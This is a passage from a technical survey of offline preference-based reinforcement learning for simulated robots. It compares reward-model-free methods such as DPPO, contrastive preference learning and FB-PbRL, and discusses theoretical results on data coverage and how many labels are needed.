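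With human labels on six walking, hopping and running datasets, DPPO averaged 79, compared with 68 for IQL trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards. The gap was larger when a robot hand had to turn a pen, where DPPO scored 76 and IQL 48. Even with the true reward, IQL scored only 53 on the pen task, and the researchers suspect that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions.

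The distance weights every step in a clip equally. If a robot walks well for 90 steps and falls in the last ten, an annotator will probably prefer the other clip, and training will push the policy away from all 100 actions. Correcting this requires other pairs in which the annotator prefers the clip with good walking.

### Writing the reward as a difference of values

Hejna and Sadigh's method, Inverse Preference Learning, keeps the value function and drops the reward network. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward that a value function implies:

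$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If an action has a $Q$-value of 10, the next state has a value $V$ of 9.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the implied reward is $10 - 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 0.6$. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preference labels train $Q$ directly. This training alternates with steps of an ordinary off-policy RL algorithm, which improve the policy and update $V$.

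The labels still don't fix the reward's zero point, and here that can keep training from converging. An offset of 0.1 per step raises every value by 10, so the values can keep climbing. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squared implied reward, which keeps rewards near zero unless fitting the labels requires larger ones. They prove that under suitable conditions the method then converges to the best policy for the penalised reward. However, the penalty sets the zero point for mathematical convenience, so it may still be wrong for tasks where success or failure ends the episode.

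Neither the penalty nor the update of $V$ needs labels, so both can use all the stored experience. Researchers can also calculate and plot $r_Q$ for a recorded transition, which answers the complaint that there is no reward to inspect. With human labels, the method was competitive with transformer reward models, and its results varied less between training runs. But it still learns values, so it needs the same protection against unrecorded actions as any other offline RL method.

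### Preferences as judgements of regret

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removes the value function as well. It assumes that annotators compare the quality of the decisions in each clip, not the total reward. Suppose a task gives a reward only at the goal, and neither of two clips reaches it, but one robot walks towards it and the other walks away. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either. A person would choose the first robot because it made better decisions.

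The *regret* of an action is how much worse it is than acting as the best policy would. The negative of the regret is the *advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The regret model replaces the summed rewards in the preference formula with summed advantages.

The next step uses a result from *maximum-entropy* RL, in which the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then satisfies

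$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action with little regret is one that the best policy takes often. Replacing the advantages with log-probabilities leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+} + e^{S^-}}, \qquad S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In a simple example, two clips have two steps each, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. In the preferred clip, a robot arm reaches for a block and closes its gripper. In the other, it reaches in the same way and then moves away. The policy currently gives reaching a probability of 0.5, closing 0.4 and moving away 0.2. $e^{S}$ is the product of a clip's action probabilities, which is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ for the preferred clip and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for the other. The predicted preference for the first clip is therefore $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$,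 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the probability of closing to 0.6 and lowers that of moving away to 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. The reaching step is the same in both clips, so its probability cancels out and does not affect the loss.

The plain loss doesn't penalize a policy for shifting probability to unrecorded actions, which is a problem offline. Suppose the policy halves the probability of every action in the example and gives the rest to actions that nobody recorded. The products become 0.05 and 0.025, the prediction is still 0.67, and the loss doesn't change. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply $S^-$ by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the original policy has a loss of 0.95 and the changed policy has a loss of 1.43. They took the idea from DPPO, where $\lambda$ serves the same purpose.

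The method provably recovers the best policy if it has unlimited labels from annotators who follow the regret model with some random error. It needs no value function because the labels already account for the later effects of each action. To judge by regret, an annotator has to know where each action leads and what the best alternative was. If a robot backs away from a drawer to get a better angle, an annotator who considers only what happens in the clip may mark it down, and the method has no later stage that could correct this mistake by showing that backing away helps later.

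### How well regret-based training works

The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The labels came from an expert agent's value estimates, so they followed the regret model by construction. The results therefore show how well the method works when its assumption holds, but provide little evidence about whether human preferences satisfy it.

Contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when there was one comparison for every two clips. With images as input instead of exact positions, it only roughly matched IQL with a learned reward, but it used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

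Its lead over IQL was larger when the labels covered every possible pair among 2,500 clips. That is about 3.1 million comparisons, too many to collect one by one. Ranking the clips from worst to best would imply all of them, but even the most efficient ranking procedure would need labels for about 24,600 pairs. Choi and colleagues build shorter ranked lists, which should suit this loss well.

The loss needs labelled clips, so for the tests with human labels, Hejna and colleagues followed DPPO and trained a network to label pairs from the rest of the stored data. In the Gemini experiments described earlier, Luu and colleagues used the same loss but had enough machine labels to skip this step. The table compares methods on the human labels from Kim's group. The "expert mix" datasets combine average and expert runs, and the "replay" datasets contain everything an agent did while it was learning.

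| Method | Hopping, expert mix | Hopping, replay | Walking, expert mix | Walking, replay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 108 | 93 | 106 | 75 | 96 |
| DPPO | 107 | 73 | 109 | 51 | 85 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 109 | 72 | 109 | 48 | 85 |
| Markovian reward model with IQL | 89 | 60 | 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 87 | 79 | 110 | 77 | 88 |

The last two rows come from Hejna's comparison. Among the newer methods with a reward model, STAR averaged 92 on these labels and DTR averaged 89. Different groups have reported averages from 70 to 88 for the Preference Transformer, so these results don't establish that either family is better.

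Hejna and colleagues suggest that the result on the walking replay data was weak because the annotator followed fixed rules and so didn't judge by regret. But DPPO doesn't assume regret, and it scores almost the same on that dataset and on the other three. The cause is more likely something the two methods share. Both rely on a similar network to label the stored data, and both copy or avoid whole clips. In replay data, good actions often occur in the middle of poor runs, and a value function is better at picking them out.

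### Learning where actions lead before knowing the task

The most substantial recent method is FB-PbRL, from *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* by Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind OPRIDE). Before anyone specifies a task, it learns from the unlabelled stored experience what each action leads to in the long run.

The central quantity is the *successor measure* $M^\pi(s,a,X)$. This is the discounted number of future steps that an agent will spend in a set of situations $X$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Once this is known, the value of the action under any reward is a weighted sum:

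$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x} M^{\pi}(s,a,x)\, r(x)$$

Suppose a robot can be in one of three rooms and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the discounted steps add up to 10. If an action leads to 2 discounted steps in the hall, 5 in the kitchen and 3 in the cellar, and the rewards are 0, 1 and −1, the action is worth $5 - 3 = 2$. If the cellar becomes the goal, only the rewards change. The successor measure obeys a recursion like the Bellman equation, with presence in a room in place of reward, so a network can learn it from transitions without reward labels.

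A store of robot data has far too many situations for a table of rooms. The *forward–backward* method, which gives FB-PbRL its first two letters, approximates the measure as a product of two short vectors:

$$M(s,a,x) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(x)$$

The backward vector $B(x)$ describes a situation, and the forward vector $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where an action leads. The vector $z$, which has 50 or 100 numbers, specifies the task. When the reward is known, $z$ is the average of $B(x)\,r(x)$ over the store, and the value of an action is $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. During pre-training, the program draws many vectors $z$ and learns a policy for each at the same time, so the task can later be changed by changing $z$.

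### Finding the task vector from preferences

With no known reward, FB-PbRL has to find $z$ from the preference labels. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of the backward vector. Let $B(\sigma)$ be the average backward vector over a clip. The preference formula then becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z^{\top}\left(B(\sigma^1) - B(\sigma^2)\right)}}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the preferred clip has an average of (0.8, 0.1) and the rejected one has an average of (0.2, 0.6). The vector $z = (1, 0)$ gives a gap of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65. Turning $z$ to (0.77, −0.64), the direction of the difference between the two averages, raises the gap to 0.78 and the probability to 0.69. With many pairs, the search finds a direction that compromises among them.

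If $B$ stays fixed, the loss is convex in $z$, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This guarantee is a little weaker in practice because the program keeps $z$ at a fixed length, and the surface of a sphere isn't a convex set. Fitting 100 numbers to a few hundred labels also carries much less risk of overfitting than fitting the 70,000 parameters of a small reward network.

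Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model, but the formula is still the Bradley–Terry model, with $z^{\top} B(x)$ as the reward. It would be equally accurate to call it a very small reward model built on features learned from the whole store. Anyone who wants to check the result can plot this reward along a recording, like any other reward.

Searching for $z$ alone has a weakness. Pre-training spreads the networks' capacity over all possible tasks, and the best $z$ may lie far from the vectors of any recorded clip. FB-PbRL therefore continues training with three updates in turn:

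1. A batch of unlabelled transitions improves $F$ and $B$ for the current $z$.
2. A batch of labelled pairs moves $z$ and reshapes $B$, so that preferred clips lie closer to $z$.
3. The policy moves towards actions with a higher $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$.

In this stage, the loss compares only the directions of the vectors, so the scores of two clips can differ by at most 2. This caps the predicted probability of preferring either clip at 88%, which limits overconfidence much as softened labels do.

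### Results on 16 control tasks

Yang and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated bodies (a running cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a point moving through four rooms), with four tasks for each. Each dataset held five million transitions collected by an exploration program that sought out unfamiliar states. A scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips per task. Each result is a score out of 1,000, averaged over five training runs.

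| Body | DPPO | OPPO | Best method with a reward model | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 309 | 569 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in four rooms | 16 | 24 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

The best method with a reward model is LiRE for the cheetah and OPRL for the rest. (The paper prints lower cheetah averages for OPPO and the search-only version, but they don't match its own task scores, so the table uses the averages of those scores.)

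Dropping the reward model doesn't explain most of FB-PbRL's large lead. DPPO and OPPO also do without one, and they scored below the best reward-based method on all four bodies. A version of FB-PbRL that kept the forward–backward networks but took its rewards from an ordinary reward model averaged 537 on the cheetah, 601 on the walker and 714 on the four-legged robot. This version kept roughly 70% of FB-PbRL's gain over earlier methods on the first two bodies and about 40% on the third.

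The RL algorithm may also explain part of the gap between FB-PbRL and the reward-based methods. Those methods used IQL, which can only reweight recorded actions, and good sequences of actions are probably rare in data from an exploration program. FB-PbRL's policy can choose whichever action its networks rate highest. This is risky with narrow data, but these datasets are broad. Running the reward-based methods with a less conservative algorithm, or giving IQL the true reward, would show how much of the gap comes from IQL's conservatism.

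FB-PbRL needs few labels. On the four-legged robot, cutting the number of labeled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by about 10%. That test used 25-step clips. Clip length also made little difference in the walker tasks, so using short clips, which are quicker to judge, could save annotators a lot of time. FB-PbRL still beat the other preference methods on the four-legged robot when one in five labels was corrupted.

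FB-PbRL took longer to train than OPRL on the four walker tasks. It needed 68.5 hours on one graphics processor (18.5 for pre-training and 50 for fine-tuning), while OPRL needed 44. Reusing the pre-trained networks for more tasks wouldn't close the gap, since fine-tuning alone takes 12.5 hours per task and OPRL's whole procedure takes 11. Stopping early would save time, because FB-PbRL outperformed the best competing method after about an hour of fine-tuning, but a laboratory would need rollouts to know that it could stop.

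### Human labels and the missing corner

The advantage mostly disappears with human labels.

| Task | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, human demonstrations | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Turning a pen, data from an imitating policy | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Pressing a button | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

FB-PbRL clearly leads only in the second row of the table. The plain version failed on the pen task, so the researchers added more encoders and an imitation term, which restores some of the conservatism the method otherwise lacks.

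The pen results are weak evidence about preference learning in any case. Yang and colleagues found that the human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time for the first pen dataset and 55% for the second, more often than random labels would. Policies that score 70 or more on that reward probably owe their success to the recordings rather than the labels, and the same doubt applies to DPPO's earlier lead over the Preference Transformer on the pen.

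FB-PbRL also failed completely at one task, scoring 6 when the point had to reach the centre of the bottom-right of the four rooms. Most of the exploration data comes from around the starting room at the top left, and very little comes from the bottom right. More accurate labels wouldn't have helped much, since earlier forward–backward networks given the true reward scored only 236 there. OPRL and CLARIFY, which use ordinary reward models, did slightly better than FB-PbRL, scoring 53 and 78.

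A test of the linear-reward assumption did not reveal the problem. The researchers fitted each task's true reward with a linear function of $B$ and reported very low errors. The error was lowest for the bottom-right room, where the reward is zero almost everywhere, so predicting zero is nearly always right. For the cheetah's walking task, the mean squared error of 0.058 means a typical error of 0.24 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1, so the fit is only approximate.

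### A relative that uses true rewards

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the mathematics of preferences for ordinary offline RL. Their method has no human labels. It samples two actions from the current policy and trains the policy until the gap between their log-probabilities satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_\beta(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a_2 \mid s)}$$

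where $\pi_\beta$ is an estimate of the behaviour policy. If $\lambda = 1$ and the first action is worth 1.0 more but is half as common in the data, the policy should choose it $e^{1} \times 0.5 \approx 1.36$ times as often as the second. Unlike a choice between two clips, this target specifies how much better one action is than the other.

The paper reports higher scores for its method than for OPPO, DPPO and the Preference Transformer on nearly every dataset they share, but the comparison isn't fair because its $Q$ comes from the benchmark's true rewards, while the others had only preferences. The method is better seen as a possible replacement for IQL after relabelling. It did well with the true reward in large ant mazes, where a policy has to join pieces of many runs, but Srinivasan and Knottenbelt didn't test it with learned rewards, which contain errors.

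### When to skip the reward model

Given the same labels and data, methods without a reward model haven't consistently outperformed methods with one. The direct methods did well on benchmarks whose recordings already contain long stretches of good behaviour, but DPPO and OPPO did badly when the stored data came from exploration. For a first attempt, an ordinary reward model with IQL is still easier to diagnose because each stage can be checked separately.

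Contrastive preference learning is a good choice when the recordings show competent behavior, the observations are images and computing time is limited. Ranked lists make it especially attractive because they supply many comparisons per clip. Annotators should see enough context to judge where each action leads. DPPO suits similar data when annotators judge only what they see, since it makes no assumption about regret. OPPO is worth trying when whole trajectories differ clearly in quality, though its results with a few hundred labels are less predictable.

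Inverse Preference Learning requires the smallest change for a laboratory that already runs offline RL and wants to train one fewer network but still have a reward it can plot. FB-PbRL makes the most sense when a large, varied dataset will be used for many tasks, with perhaps 200 labels for each. Before choosing it, the laboratory should check how often the states that each new task requires appear in the recordings.

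## What is lost when the agent cannot gather new trajectories

The most obvious problem with working offline is that the agent cannot fill gaps in its recordings, as FB-PbRL's failure in the bottom-right room showed. Nobody can judge the new policy's own behaviour either, because the policy never acts until training is over. It is also hard to tell which step in a clip was responsible for the clip's label. Online training has this problem too, but an online agent can repeat a run with one action changed, so that the next comparison tests that action. An offline agent can learn from such a comparison only if the recordings already include two runs that differ in this way.

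Theorists have quantified these losses, mostly by calculating how many labelled runs would guarantee a good policy on the hardest task that meets certain assumptions. The number ranges from thousands to more than anyone could collect, depending on the assumptions.

### Coverage in numbers

The usual measure of missing data is the concentrability coefficient. If $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, then

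$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction where the best policy always turns left, but only 5% of the recorded runs do. The coefficient is $1/0.05 = 20$. If no recorded run turns left, the coefficient is infinite, and the data cannot show what lies to the left.

The coefficient also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the stored data. Suppose the model's root-mean-square error on the store is 0.1. If all of that error is on the left turn, the error there is $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$, and the new policy encounters it on every run.

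New episodes shrink the coefficient quickly. If the laboratory runs the new policy and adds as many runs as the store already held, half of the data comes from that policy, so its coefficient is at most 2. If people also annotate those runs, their labels correct the reward model in the states the policy visits. This is why DeepMind's team could repair delusions with new robot episodes, and why a fixed store offers no equivalent.

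The annotated pairs need coverage of their own. Pace and colleagues define a separate coverage coefficient for the trajectories that annotators compare. A store may contain thousands of left turns, but if no labelled clip includes one, the reward for left turns is still a guess.

A stricter version of the coefficient compares the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose a task has ten junctions, each with one right turn and one wrong one, and the recorded runs choose at random. Each right turn appears in half of the runs, so the state–action coefficient is 2. On average, only one run in 1,024 makes all ten right turns, so the trajectory coefficient is 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the state–action coefficient never exceeds the trajectory coefficient and that the gap can grow exponentially with the number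 of steps. It therefore matters a great deal which coefficient must be small for preference learning to work.

### Planning for the least favourable reward

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, gives an answer based on trajectories. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function that fits the labels best. It then keeps every other reward function that fits almost as well, and chooses the policy

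$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \text{plausible set}} \bigl( J(\pi; r) - J(\mu; r) \bigr)$$

where $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's expected total reward under $r$, and $\mu$ stands for the recorded behaviour. Suppose two reward functions survive. A cautious policy beats the recorded behaviour by 3 under one and by 2 under the other, while a bold policy beats it by 8 under one and loses to it by 4 under the other. The worst cases are 2 and −4, so FREEHAND picks the cautious policy.

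Subtracting $J(\mu; r)$ is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in return between runs. Without the subtraction, a reward function shifted down by a constant could look like the worst case for every policy.

With known dynamics, and without constants, the guarantee is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \kappa \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{tr}}\, d}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $d$ measures how complicated the reward can be, and $C_{\text{tr}}$ is the trajectory coefficient of the policy that the learner hopes to match. The data don't have to cover every policy, only that one. Structure in the reward can make the true requirement much milder than $C_{\text{tr}}$. The method also has a reassuring fallback: with high probability, the learned policy is about as good as the recorded behaviour or better, even if the data cover nothing else.

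The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a lopsided comparison reveals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is about 5 if total rewards range from 0 to 1, and about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 10. When one run is better by 10, annotators pick the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, so their labels reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. The number of labels in the guarantee grows with $\kappa^2$. This is a worst case, since most stores also contain closer pairs, but Zhan and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

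### A case that no number of labels can solve

Zhan and colleagues also prove that good state–action coverage is not always enough. Their hard case reduces to two choices, which can be illustrated with two people operating a robot arm. One operator always moves the arm quickly towards the object and then places it slowly, while the other approaches slowly and places quickly. The annotators prefer either speed or care, and the learner has to find out which.

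If the annotator likes speed, each fast move earns 1 and each slow move earns 0. If the annotator likes care, the rewards are reversed. Every recorded run contains one fast move and one slow one, so it earns 1 in both cases. Every comparison is therefore a tie, and no number of labels can reveal which preference the annotator has. The best policy earns 2, with two fast moves if the annotator likes speed and two slow moves if the annotator likes care. Whatever policy the learner chooses, the amounts by which it falls short of 2 in the two cases add up to at least 2.

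Each kind of move appears in half the runs at each step, so the state–action coefficient is only 2. The trajectory coefficient is infinite because neither operator made two fast moves or two slow ones in the same run. Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from judgements of whole trajectories is intrinsically harder than learning from step-by-step rewards.

Shorter clips would solve this problem, because comparing a fast approach with a slow one shows which the annotators prefer. The theory assumes that annotators judge complete runs, but most of the experiments in earlier sections used segments. When the stored runs come from operators with fixed habits, it is therefore worth cutting some clips short enough to separate those habits.

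Annotators could also compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case that needs only step-level coverage, and $\kappa$ then depends on how much a single action can matter instead of on the total reward. But the comparison is demanding, because the annotator has to judge which action would turn out better if the best policy took over afterwards, much as in the regret model behind contrastive preference learning.

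### The price of one label per run

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more hopeful result. They begin with runs that each carry one number, a noisy measurement of the total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, learns a reward function $r$ and a value function $f$ together. For the current policy, it finds the pair that minimises

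$$L_{\text{policy}}(\pi, f) + \beta\, L_{\text{Bellman}}(\pi, r, f) + \beta\, L_{\text{label}}(r)$$

- $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the value that $f$ gives to the policy's actions minus the value it gives to the recorded actions, averaged over the store and summed over the steps. Minimising it makes the policy look as bad as the other two terms allow.
- $L_{\text{Bellman}}$ measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation with reward $r$. A correction removes the part of the error that comes from random transitions.
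- $L_{\text{label}}$ is the squared difference between each run's label and the sum of $r$ over its steps.

The policy then shifts probability towards actions with high values of $f$, and the cycle repeats. After the last round, the agent picks a policy at random from all the rounds before each run.

Suppose the labels fit equally well whether a shortcut earns 0.2 or 0.8. If the current policy takes the shortcut more often than the recordings do, the minimisation selects 0.2. The usual method has no such step, because it fits the reward model once and then relabels the stored trajectories. Jia and colleagues' theoretical bound for a reward model fixed in advance requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might return, since a fixed model could overrate any of them. OPAC needs coverage only of the best policy.

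For a task with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Ren and Xie prove that OPAC's shortfall after $n$ labelled runs is at most about

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, where $C$ is the state–action coefficient. With $H = 10$ and $C = 2$, a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10 takes $10^4 \times 2 = 20{,}000$ runs. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this by 16 if the shortfall must stay at 1. If it may grow to 2 out of 20, the same relative error, the factor is 4, which gives 80,000 runs.

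Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest tasks. Their proof uses a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labels. A rough calculation shows where $H^2$ comes from. With $H = 10$, a label can range from 0 to 10, so its noise can have a standard deviation of 5. If 10,000 runs are split evenly between the two actions at each step, comparing the average labels of the two halves gives a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/5000} = 0.1$. The learner can therefore miss a difference of about 0.1 at each of the ten steps, and lose about 1 in total.

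This argument depends on the totals being noisy. If they were exact, eleven suitably varied runs would be enough to work out the effect of every action in that chain. With a separate reward on every step, the known minimum number of runs grows as $H^3$ instead of $H^4$, so for a ten-step task, having only one label per run raises that minimum roughly tenfold.

For preferences, OPAC replaces the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss. The guarantee keeps its $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ term, multiplied by constants that describe how informative the comparisons are. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed. But their total rewards range from 0 to $H$, and $\kappa$ in FREEHAND's guarantee grows exponentially with that range, so the constants may matter more than $H^2$ in long tasks. The matching lower bound applies only to numerical labels.

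These numbers look pessimistic compared with experiments. At 10% relative error, the formula gives about two million labelled runs for a 100-step task with $C = 2$, while several methods in earlier sections learned useful rewards from a few hundred comparisons of 100-step clips. Those tasks are much easier than the worst case because similar states usually earn similar rewards, and a network can generalise between them. The formula is more useful for judging how the number of labelled runs grows than for deciding how many runs to label.

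### Why the two coverage conditions differ

Every algorithm fails on Zhan's hard case, which has a state–action coefficient of 2, yet OPAC has a guarantee that depends on the same coefficient. The results are compatible because they assume different data. Ren and Xie require the recorded runs to come from a single Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state and step. The two operators' combined runs don't meet this requirement, because the speed of the approach predicts the speed of the placement even when the arm is in the same state.

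If one operator chose each speed by a separate coin toss, a quarter of the runs would be fast–fast and a quarter slow–slow. Comparing these two kinds of run would soon show which one the annotators prefer. With this kind of data, errors in the reward for different steps can cancel out in some runs but not in all of them.

Jia and colleagues proved a lemma based on this idea, and Ren and Xie use an improved version. If a reward function's squared error on the totals of recorded runs averages $e^2$, then its average error on a new policy's totals is at most $e\sqrt{HC}$. For the ten junctions, $HC$ is 20, whereas the obvious argument about whole trajectories would use 1,024. The learner never needs a perfect run, because it can estimate the value of a right turn at the third junction by comparing runs that include it with runs that don't, while the effects of the other turns average out.

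The Markov assumption is doubtful for many real stores. Recordings from several operators, scripts and earlier agents mix different policies, and each run usually follows just one. Even a single operator may place an object carefully because the grasp felt loose, which the recorded state might not show. Random motion comes closer to satisfying the assumption, which may be another reason to keep it in the store. A laboratory could test the assumption by checking whether early choices predict later ones among runs that pass through similar states.

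Zhan's analysis also covers rewards that depend on the whole run, such as a bonus for finishing in a particular order, while OPAC's guarantee assumes the reward is a sum over steps.

### When every step has to succeed

If a robot must complete ten assembly steps and one mistake ruins the item, the outcome is the product of ten rewards, each 0 or 1, rather than their sum. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such outcomes can take a number of runs proportional to $2^H$, even with simple dynamics and a state–action coefficient of 2.

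Suppose each step has one right action and one wrong one, and the recordings choose at random. Only one run in 1,024 succeeds. All the others get the same label, whether they contain one mistake or ten, so a failure rules out a single sequence and reveals almost nothing about any individual step. In terms of success probability, the bound on the average shortfall is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

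Getting below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ runs. The table compares this with the formula for a summed reward at 10% relative error and $C = 2$. Both columns describe worst cases, and the last one ignores constants, so their growth matters more than the exact numbers.

| Steps | Random runs that succeed at every step | Runs needed when only complete success counts | Runs needed for a summed reward |
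|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | More than 256 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | More than 260,000 | 80,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | More than 270 billion | 320,000 |

Success labels are more useful when the recorded operators are competent. If the operators choose correctly 90% of the time at each step, about 35% of ten-step runs succeed, and the learner can copy those runs. Comparisons between failures, progress curves and lists of completed subtasks also help, because they show how far a run got before it went wrong. Success labels alone are therefore a poor choice for long tasks with recordings of unskilled operators, even if the labels are cheap.

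Ren and Xie also describe rules between a sum and a product for which the number of runs grows only polynomially. Roughly, a difference in one step's reward must remain visible in the final outcome and in the value estimates for earlier steps.

### A guarantee with practical training

FREEHAND's search over all plausible rewards is too hard to compute with neural networks. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a game in which a policy learns to increase its lead in reward over the recorded behaviour and a reward model learns to reduce that lead. The reward model is penalised for moving away from the reward that best fits the labels. For each pair of unlabelled runs, the penalty is how much the gap between their total rewards changes. If the fitted reward puts one run ahead by 3 and the reward model puts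 it ahead by 1, the penalty is 2.

APPO removes the separate adversarial reward. Like Inverse Preference Learning, it calculates the reward that a value function implies, so training the value function also trains the adversary. It alternates between two familiar updates, one for the value function and one for the policy.

APPO's guarantee still assumes trajectory coverage, and the number of labels it requires grows with the square of the trajectory coefficient. For the ten junctions, that square is about a million. Halving the acceptable shortfall also multiplies the number of unlabelled runs by 16 in Kang and Oh's bound for APPO, compared with 4 in FREEHAND's. The lemma used for OPAC suggests that the trajectory condition may be stricter than necessary for Markov data.

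Kang and Oh tested APPO on the eight robot-arm tasks that Choi's group built for LiRE, using labels from a scripted teacher. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 49% for an ordinary Markovian reward model with IQL. With 1,000 labels, the averages were 56% and 51%. Results varied widely by task. APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, which the ordinary model almost never did, but only 27% of the time at sweeping, compared with 87% for the ordinary model. With 500 labels, the ordinary model did better on five of the eight tasks.

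LiRE reported 75% with 500 labels on these tasks, so better use of the labels seems to help more than APPO's form of pessimism. The two can be combined, because APPO can start from any fitted reward. The theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the tested version of APPO, which compares 25-step segments instead of whole runs and drops the learned transition model.

### Learning behaviour that no recording shows whole

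A policy can still learn a behaviour that no stored run contains from start to finish. For example, Shin and colleagues taught a point robot to circle anticlockwise using stored journeys between random places on a five-by-three grid of points. All six people in the pilot study managed to teach this behaviour. The same journeys also produced policies that circled clockwise, stayed near the top, or traced a "2" or a "Z". In a separate maze, 25 chosen comparisons were enough to teach the robot to take a longer route around a region the supervisor wanted it to avoid.

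Their pole-balancing experiment started from worse data, 1,000 runs of 200 steps each produced by a random controller. In the task, a pole is hinged to a cart that moves along a track. They changed the simulator so that a run continued after the pole fell or the cart left the visible track. They then trained one policy to balance the pole and two to swing it round, one in each direction.

| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the random data | Steps out of 200 with the trained policy |
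|---|---|---|
| Balancing upright | 23 | 111 |
| Swinging clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swinging anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The balancing policy kept the pole up for 111 steps, almost five times as long as the random controller but only a little over half of the run. Pessimistic algorithms can do well with a meaningless reward when the recorded behaviour is already good, but that can't explain these results, because no recording showed the pole balanced for long or a completed circle.

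The difference between the two coefficients explains how this is possible. Suppose that at each of the 12 points around the edge of the grid, a quarter of the recorded moves continue anticlockwise. The state–action coefficient is then about 4. If moves were chosen independently with these odds, only about one run in 17 million would complete the circuit, but the value function can learn each move from a different journey and join them.

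Joining parts of different trajectories works only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. The point robot's state includes both position and velocity, so the end of one journey can lead into the middle of another. If the state gave only the position, the algorithm might join a segment that ends with the robot moving left to one that begins with it moving right. The short comparisons also helped, because they gave the reward model separate evidence about each part of the circle.

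Both systems are also small. The maze robot's state is four numbers, and 200,000 random steps can cover most of what a cart and pole can do. A robot arm would rarely learn a stable grasp from random motion alone. For harder tasks, the stored data needs to include recordings of each difficult part, even if no recording combines them.

### What a little interaction recovers

Many laboratories can allow some new runs on the robot, even if they can't train on it from scratch. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study BRIDGE, a method that starts with expert demonstrations and then uses human comparisons.

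1. It trains one network to imitate the experts and another to predict the next state.
2. It draws a boundary around the imitating policy, which contains every policy whose runs would look sufficiently similar. With $n$ demonstrations, the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
3. It picks two policies from inside the boundary that would be informative to compare, and a person chooses between a run from each. The answers narrow down the set of policies, and the cycle repeats.

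The researchers measure *regret*, the total amount by which the policies tried over $T$ rounds fall short of the best one. Without constants, it is at most

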